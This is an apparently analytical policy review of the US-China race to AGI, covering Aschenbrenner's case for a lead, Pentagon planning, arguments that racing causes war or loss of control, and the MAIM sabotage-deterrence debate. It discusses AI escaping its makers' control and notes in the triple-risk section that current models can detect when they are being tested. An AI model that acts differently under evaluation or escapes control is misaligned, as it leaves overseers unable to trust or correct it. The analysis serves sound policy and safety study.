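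## The case for preparing early and staying ahead

Many people who want the United States to hurry agree that advanced AI could escape control. They conclude that the more careful country should be far enough ahead to be able to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first influential version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He reasons that superintelligence will shift military power, that a hostile state may get it first, that a country that starts late cannot catch up, and that a country with a long lead can use some of that time to work on safety.

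### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led forces, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could make a war just as one-sided. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against rivals with nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find their submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable their missiles.

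Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its equipment and trained with it. The example is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a discovery becomes a usable weapon. But the case for preparing would hold even with a smaller advantage, as long as it left the country in second place open to coercion for several years.

In 2024 American models were well ahead, and Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by building more and by stealing. Chinese factories could already make AI chips, and though these were perhaps two to three times worse value than Nvidia's, he thought a determined government could afford the difference. China had also added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. SCSP (2025), an American think tank on technology and national security, put China's electricity output in 2022 at 8,950 terawatt-hours, about twice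 the American figure of 4,439. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, using robotic police and near-perfect lie detection. He admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend, but he follows the deterrence model and would not rely on their restraint.

Catching up later might be impossible if AI speeds up research. OpenAI illustrates the problem with the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. If military science advances by a century every decade, then when the last submarine first goes to sea, the science will already be fifty years past where planners expected it to be when that submarine retires. Governments also tend to start late. According to RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind recent shocks, but they mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they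 might take and had to improvise. A late start matters more for power stations and secure data centres because they take years to build. A contingency plan takes months to write, so delay does less harm there unless the crisis comes first.

Aschenbrenner finally argues that a lead matters for safety as well as power. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and thinks developers may need to pause for about six months partway through to make sure they can control the results. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and spends six months on testing while China continues at its usual pace. The United States would still be three months ahead when it resumed. If it had started only one month ahead, it would end up five months behind, so a government afraid of falling behind would not pause. Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of about two years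 and thinks two months would leave no margin for safety.

The formal models partly support Aschenbrenner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and Roussel and colleagues found that a clear leader can gain by pausing even while its rival races. The idea has also spread well beyond him. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations.

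Leverage matters to Aschenbrenner because he sees little hope of a treaty between equals. He argues that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme to build more would not have upset the balance. If a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, one country could gain dominance through a single secret programme. He would therefore have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

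That offer would come at a time when Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, while the laggard can still stop the leader. China would also have to trust the United States to keep a promise it would soon be strong enough to break. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a state cannot bind itself now not to exploit power it will have later.

### From essays to government plans

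In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. The commission did not say when the programme should slow down, although Aschenbrenner thinks a lead is valuable in large part because it allows the leader to do so.

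Jim Mitre of RAND gave the Senate a broader warning in March 2025. The first problem in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind. The state that built one before its rivals would have a first-mover advantage. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. RAND already runs exercises for such events. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants work through an AGI crisis with a simulated national security adviser.

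Two of Mitre's other points count against simply racing. The history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it, and pursuing AGI could bring on the conflict that each side hopes to deter. His testimony is therefore a better argument for planning and military adoption than for a crash programme. At the same hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said the Pentagon needed outside partners "moving at breakneck speed" (The Washington Times, 2025).

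Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, tries to separate military readiness from the race to superintelligence. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, he calls for the United States to dominate China economically and militarily. But he thinks the race to AGI "cannot be won with China—only survived", and he proposes a treaty. Meanwhile, he wants the armed forces to adopt AI much faster and plan for commando raids, hypersonic strikes and attempts to assassinate leading AI researchers. He also wants research on controlling AI to be funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Beall's distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because the power plants and data centres he wants for competing with China could also train a superintelligence.

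Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a provision of the annual defence act listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, became law in December 2025. It required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's tasks include forecasting the routes to AGI, assessing whether rivals are pursuing it, developing options for defence against hostile uses, and assessing how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including people's ability to override it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends that December.

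In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks sent the Pentagon a list of questions for the committee, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026). The case for staying ahead depends on the answers to these questions, which include how precisely the department can estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI, whether AI that improves AI could give one side an enduring lead, how China might sabotage American development, and whether the United States would notice a secret Chinese data centre.

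In June, Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) went further by proposing an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" that would run war games, plan how to work with AI companies in an emergency, and assess whether the Pentagon should lead its own secure AGI project. The Pentagon's new Super Intelligence Office, which is separate from this proposal, is the department's existing AI office under a new name, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

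Planning has gone furthest outside government. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from a scenario in which AGI is imminent or already exists. Its author, Jacob Stokes, served as a national security official under President Obama. Some of his recommendations are mild: tracking the inputs to AGI, discussing it with allies and China, and cushioning its effects on society. But he also wants officials to rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI programme, including when and how they would step in, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first.

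The possible interventions range from diplomacy to bombing data centres. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks on an AGI programme "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes considers military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Officials can rehearse strikes without deciding to carry them out, and doing so might teach them how bad the choices are. But if Chinese officials learned of the rehearsal, they would find it hard to distinguish from a decision to strike.

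The proposal to steal a Chinese AGI also weakens Aschenbrenner's premise that the United States could not recover from a late start, because it might be able to copy the technology soon after China built it. CNAS is less worried than he is about coming second, because a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail.

### Speed as a way out of uncertainty

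Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives a different reason for moving quickly. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the worst danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period before AGI and leave governments fewer chances to miscalculate.

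Kreps also expects AGI, once it exists, to make crises safer. A government could use AGI to forecast how a blockade would unfold, including how the other side would interpret it. Rivals could keep their own systems but agree on common assumptions and formats so they could compare forecasts.

This requires that governments can follow each other's progress. Kreps assumes that they can see test results, the size of training runs and other signs of capability, and she suggests tracking computing power and electricity use. She concedes that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. Her advice is also hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's, because he wants to lock down American laboratories to preserve their lead, whereas she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon.

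The benefit of speed depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is 20 years away, cutting the wait by a quarter would remove five years of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, who argues against racing in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If AGI is only two years away, the same cut would remove six months of uncertainty and leave safety researchers 18 months instead of 24.

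The uncertainty might continue even after AGI is developed. CNAS warns that its arrival may not be a distinct or observable event, and rivals would still have to guess how quickly each other's systems were improving. Kreps wants governments to see signs of capability, but in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this kind of information can lead nearly equal rivals to abandon their precautions. A fast and open race could therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of losing control of AI.

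### Keeping the lead and spending it well

A country that is nine months ahead can pause for six months without losing its lead, but nothing obliges it to. In the United States, companies hold the lead, and a company that is nine months ahead of China may be only one month ahead of an American competitor. If it paused alone, it would lose its place in the market, however far behind China was. A rule that bound every American developer would solve this problem, and so would a single national project, which Aschenbrenner expected the government to create. But a lack of domestic rivals would not by itself make a national project careful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists seven features that such a project would need to reduce the risks.

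The government would also need to know how large its lead was. Suppose intelligence agencies put it between three and fifteen months. The middle of that range is nine, but if the true lead were three, a six-month pause would leave the country three months behind. Officials who fear that outcome will be tempted to plan for the low figure and never pause.

There is little sign yet that the Pentagon is using America's lead to be careful. Its AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. The office does not oversee how companies train AI, so its staffing is only indirect evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion. Supporters of a lead can also reply that a country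 without one doesn't have the option of using it to be careful, and that Congress could decide in advance which test results would trigger a pause.

Theft is a more immediate problem. If Chinese spies copied the newest American model on the day a six-month pause began, the nine-month lead would vanish and the United States would end the pause six months behind. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months unless the laboratories radically improved their security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that better laboratory security would not be enough, because American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which could be compromised. Congress has made a start. According to Lawfare, another section of the 2025 defence act has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and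 sabotage by foreign states. Until such protection works, money spent on faster American development may speed up China's as well, so the argument for a lead also supports putting security first.

China might also respond to a large American lead by cutting its own precautions. If that let it work one and a half times as fast, it would make nine months' progress during a six-month American pause, enough to erase a nine-month lead. Aschenbrenner recognises that a less cautious China could overtake the United States, and he proposes a longer lead as the remedy. With a two-year lead, the United States would still be fifteen months ahead after the same pause. A rival that far behind would also have less reason to cut precautions, since doing so would probably not win it the race. Export controls could help too, because a developer that drops its precautions still needs chips.

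These replies are fairly good for a country that is two years ahead. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that the current American lead is a matter of months, so the United States would first have to widen it while its rival could see what it was doing. Aschenbrenner himself says the risks are greatest in a tight race, and the United States would have to start building a two-year lead under those conditions.

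## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

If the United States built the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants, China would have time to see its defeat coming and try to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that every race for superintelligence has this flaw. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive in war, but argue that anything so powerful could also provoke a war, escape its makers' control and end democracy in the country that built it.

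### The premises

The argument has six premises.

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
2. States put their own survival first, reason soundly and understand what superintelligence would mean.
3. A state that sees a rival approaching such an advantage may attack the rival's project while it still can.
4. Superintelligence could give one state this advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would make it harder to control.
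5. The few people in charge of it would be as far ahead of their fellow citizens as of foreign armies.
6. Racing makes war, loss of control and the concentration of power more likely, because it encourages haste and secrecy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race endangers every state in it, including the winner, so informed states would prefer that nobody raced.

The first two premises of this argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that China's leaders have grasped its importance, come from the advocates of racing. The advocates need both, because the United States could accept coming second if the advantage were not decisive, and it would have no rival to beat if China's leaders had not grasped the importance of superintelligence.

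Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of attack by China. China might fail to notice what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but construction, supply chains and electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can copy the work, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China may see an attack as the only way left to stop the project.

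The link between a decisive advantage and loss of control is less obvious. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up with their own projects or see the outcome early enough to interfere. A decisive lead therefore requires a sudden jump, perhaps from AI that improves itself. Methods that control today's systems may fail on a far stronger one. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is. They claim only that people who believe AI could give a decisive advantage should consider loss of control more likely and more harmful than other people do.

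The premise that racing would concentrate power at home challenges Aschenbrenner's hope that the American constitution would keep a victorious United States free. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligence would do so only if its designers had made it put the law above its operators' instructions. A secret crash programme would leave the public little time to debate such limits. A slow project would concentrate power too, so this is a better argument for public oversight than for restraint.

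The conclusion depends mostly on the decisive advantage and on the assumption that states put survival first. A state that wants only safety would be as safe if nobody raced as it would be if it were dominant, so even a modest risk should deter it from racing. A state that also wants supremacy, as Qi suspects both powers do, would weigh the risk against the value of supremacy, and might race even if it were sure that its rival would not. Katzke and Futerman's claim that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough to make both powers prefer restraint therefore holds only for the first kind of state.

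### Being overtaken, starting a war and losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also argues that racing would endanger the United States in three ways.

The first is being overtaken, since at most one country can win the race and it might be China. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at present, so an American sprint could prompt it to start racing and then win.

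The second is war. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to strike a nuclear power. But a race could make an ordinary crisis, over Taiwan for example, harder to contain. Armed forces would hand more decisions to software. Neither side could count the other's AI as it counts missiles, so both might expect to win. One side might also not know that hackers had already broken into its systems.

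The third danger, absent from earlier arms races, is losing control of the technology. Developers train AI by rewarding what it does, which reveals little about why it does it, and current models can often detect when they are being tested. Competition adds what Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers judge whether a system is safe and nine decide to wait, the tenth can still release it, so the least cautious developer sets the level of risk for everyone.

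Supporters of speed answer that research on alignment, which means making AI do what its makers intend, may depend on very capable models to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) offer three replies in *Against racing to AGI*.

Alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophes on their list. The other four are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a chain of disruptions ending in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. If the five were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19 per cent.

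They also reply that the remedies for these other dangers are largely political. Better AI might help negotiators, but it cannot make a legislature deliberate, or two governments come to trust each other, as quickly as a model can be trained.

The third reply is that racing undermines safety research. A test that shows a model is dangerous is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a race often can't. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI assistants might make up some of the lost time, but a company under pressure would be tempted to use them to build stronger models instead.

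In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious harm before any human can intervene. He also expects AI, including systems stolen from companies that neglected security in their hurry, to help small groups make biological weapons. His argument relies on neither superintelligence nor a decisive advantage, so someone who doubts that any AI could defeat a nuclear power can reject the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* and still accept his.

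### Trust rather than sacrifice

The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman quote him to make clear that they are not asking states for such a sacrifice. They think a state that holds back gives up very little, provided its rival holds back too, which makes the race a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

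Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their arguments turn one game into the other. They start with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assign and revise them in three steps. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome for one country | Advocate's view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
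| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the final numbers, restraint is the better choice for a country that sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman's own illustration has a much larger reward for mutual restraint, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still keep the peace. But these numbers come from the authors' judgement, and the last revision is generous because it counts the benefits of active cooperation, such as joint safety research, as part of the reward for mutual restraint. Two hostile countries could fail to achieve those benefits even if neither raced.

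Without trust, a state may race even though it fears the result. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It believes that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because that is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. So would a 15 per cent chance that going ahead would start a ruinous war, since the combined risk of going ahead would then be more than 23 per cent.

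This argument holds only if leaders fear winning the race and believe that their rivals fear it too. Katzke and Futerman assume that they do because the case for racing relies on the same assumption. They can therefore show that a well-informed advocate of racing is inconsistent, but not that the people now in power would hold back. The evidence on that is discouraging. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", reported in September 2026, and judge that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

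### Objections and replies

Critics of restraint mostly reply that China will race anyway. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which responded to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

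Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they think no such rival exists. An American sprint would help convince Chinese officials that they had to race, whereas restraint would make them less likely to, and the United States could also offer agreements or threaten penalties. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it is much less useful to a president whose intelligence agencies report that China has already begun, because in their own table racing then scores 1 and restraint scores 0.

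Leaders may also not believe that AI could escape control. Katzke and Futerman can reply that war and the concentration of power would still be reasons to hold back. But a leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect anyone to go to war over it. And concentrated power threatens citizens more than it threatens whoever holds it, so an ambitious president or party chairman might welcome it. The case for restraint depends more on persuading leaders that AI could escape control than Katzke and Futerman admit.

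A country that slows down alone may gain no safety, as in the RAND model. Roussel and colleagues found that a clear leader can gain by pausing, but even they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence after the race and lose control of it.

Rendall and his co-authors partly answer this objection with advice that the United States could follow on its own. They say it should avoid goading China, put more into safety research and give the results away. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or rogue Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. A rival that is racing still does not want to lose control of its AI, so it would probably adopt a safety method that took little effort, though it would be less likely to adopt one that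 slowed it down.

Rendall and colleagues recommend joint safety research with China, starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. They are less hopeful than Katzke and Futerman about a treaty to limit AI's capabilities, because better algorithms will probably eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### Which preparations remain

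These authors oppose faster AI development when its main purpose is to reach AGI or superintelligence first. They do not oppose AI development in general, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to an American policy of staying ahead in technology. In practice, that distinction would be as hard to maintain as Beall's distinction between military readiness and the race to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with Brundage about slowing the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat holding back competitors as part of racing, while Brundage would keep export controls and use them as a bargaining tool. A country could buy advanced chips if it accepted common safety standards and let inspectors check its compliance. If it cheated, the supplier could stop selling it chips or even switch them off remotely.

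Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about sabotage. Threatening it might buy time for safety research, but if AI projects became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only way to carry it out. Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten force in extreme cases against a state that had broken agreed rules. Katzke and Futerman expect that the fear of war would usually be sufficient enforcement.

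Critics of racing take a more qualified position on military adoption. Katzke and Futerman would deal with autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare in separate agreements, because they expect a treaty covering all AI to fail. Rendall and his co-authors are most worried about leaving nuclear decisions to machines.

Brundage argues that the United States and China should each want the other's best AI models to be safe from theft, just as each prefers the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded. Katzke and Futerman caution, however, that moving a whole national project into one fortified site would give an enemy a single target.

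Brundage also wants governments to prepare for crises early. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and he warns that such channels may be too slow for a flash war unless governments adapt them in advance.

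## The case for deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

The United States and China would not have to trust each other to hold back if each could stop the other's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on that ability, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if any state made a bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since every state can foresee this, none would make the bid. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

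Proponents reason that a rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not its makers can control it. If they can, their country might overpower all others, as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs, and if they can't, the AI endangers everyone. A state that has fallen behind therefore has reason to disable the project while it still can.

The strategy has two other parts. Non-proliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue groups. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

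MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone advises. They also want governments to make this less dangerous by telling each other which projects they would not tolerate, starting with mild responses, and allowing inspections. In Root's simplest game, the rivals end up sabotaging each other, which supports the prediction but not the recommendation, because both would do better by cooperating.

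### Striking first instead of striking back

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first, at something its rival has not yet built. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption, though it is really prevention.

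In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War because it depends on first strikes that succeed, while nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike could not disarm the other. Mazarr would rather have both countries promise to leave each other's AI alone and make themselves harder to hurt.

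For MAIM to work, both sides have to recognise a limit on AI development, detect when a rival crosses it and be able to stop the rival's project. The rival must also believe the threat of sabotage, and the two sides need some control over escalation. Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions better than MAIM does.

| Condition | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which arrives by degrees |
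| Seeing it crossed | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Spies or inspectors have to judge what software can do |
| Carrying out the threat | Enough weapons survive to devastate the attacker | An attack may only delay the project |
| A believable threat | The victim has already suffered the worst | The saboteur risks a war that has not started |
| Control of escalation | Nobody acts unless someone attacks | States may attack each other repeatedly in peacetime |

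Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find four missing from MAIM and three in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features matter only for retaliation. For example, a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That is a fair answer on attribution, but a threat to strike first still has to meet the conditions in the table.

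### A line that both sides can see

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a state could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. Events since then support his argument. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the pace of progress has already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and no single event marked the change.

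Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. If a government misjudges where the line is, a rival can use mild sabotage to warn it that it has gone too far. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because both governments would notice a blackout, while a laboratory that hands one more research task to AI produces no comparable event.

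Another problem, Abecassis thinks, is that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at something easier to observe, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Since companies already have such data centres, the two countries would have to give up AI projects that they now consider normal and profitable.

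A rival also has to find out what the other state is doing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide its data centres or spread the work across many sites, and that even a visible data centre reveals little about how capable its models are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that laboratories are poorly protected against foreign spies. Inspectors and methods for confirming chips' locations could later supplement espionage.

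Abecassis thinks this plan is circular. Governments are supposed to make a rival accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but that would look like blackmail.

China could also have accurate intelligence about an American project and still fail to see it as a threat. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American research closely, but he notes that many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

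### Delay or denial

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already cripple an advanced AI project, because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay a project, because developers notice when training goes wrong and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but did not stop them.

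Physical attacks on computing sites would cause a delay of roughly one to five years, according to a 2026 estimate. The underlying model combines forecasts of each country's computing power with an estimate of how much that power speeds up research. It assumes that the attacked country keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to keep building on schedule.

Under that assumption, even losing 90 per cent of its computing power would not by itself set a country back much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the country's computing power triples every year and has reached 100 units when an attack destroys 90. If new data centres still open on time, the country has 210 units a year later instead of 300, which puts it about four months behind where it would have been.

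Attacks that also hold up replacements cause longer delays, but in the model no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. Earlier attacks can cause longer delays, but a government would then have little evidence that the project was dangerous. The country under attack could also recover much of the lost time by giving 90 per cent of its remaining computing power to its leading developer. After a weak attack, that developer might have more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

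Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can set up something more stable, so a delay of a few years would not defeat its purpose. But the time gained might be less useful, because after an attack a government would probably move its AI into fortified sites under military control and put weapons ahead of safety research. The estimate covers only attacks on computing power. Covert sabotage might work better or worse, and investors might refuse to rebuild what an enemy could destroy again.

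China has the stronger motive for such attacks because it is behind, but it would also find them especially difficult. It would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with less ability to strike at long range, and its own developers depend on some of the same chip suppliers. The threat may therefore be much less mutual than the name suggests.

### Whether a rival would give in

A state that expects sabotage may still race. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a government and sabotage would defeat it half the time. If a defeated bid leaves the government no worse off than giving up, the bid is worth 50 on average and restraint is worth nothing. The threat deters only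 if restraint lets the government keep something it would otherwise lose, such as its ordinary AI industry, or brings equal restraint from its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project that it could have spent on research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it kept going after several rounds of mild sabotage, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that no state would make a bid for dominance.

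A state may also have reasons not to carry out sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review, a statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes would change as governments understood the danger, and they compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think a state could demonstrate its resolve in small steps. But the steps a rival would find believable would probably cause only short delays, and it would be less likely to believe threats of the larger attacks needed to cause long ones.

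### Escalation and the price of staying vulnerable

Rehman and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research closely and is ready to start a war over ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself. Without agreed responses, they argue, states would still panic and attack, but with less warning. Russia, which has little hope of building superintelligence, might prefer war if it could no longer disrupt or steal its rivals' models.

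They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But a government that adopts MAIM must also prepare the sabotage, and a rival that discovers hidden access to its data centres cannot easily tell whether the intruder wants to deter a bid for dominance or to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as racing, because it is meant to slow both sides. If only one side could carry out the threat, though, MAIM would help that side win.

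MAIM also conflicts with the need to secure AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney says this could mean putting data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and keeping cybersecurity below the highest level. But non-proliferation requires laboratories to keep their models away from criminals and terrorists. Security would have to stop a criminal gang while still letting in a foreign intelligence agency, and the gap between their abilities will narrow as AI makes ordinary hackers more capable.

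Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States hides and fortifies its projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They consider it risky, though not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear lines and agreed responses. It would preserve the chance of an American victory, which MAIM would give up. But if both countries adopted it, each would have to guess what the other was building.

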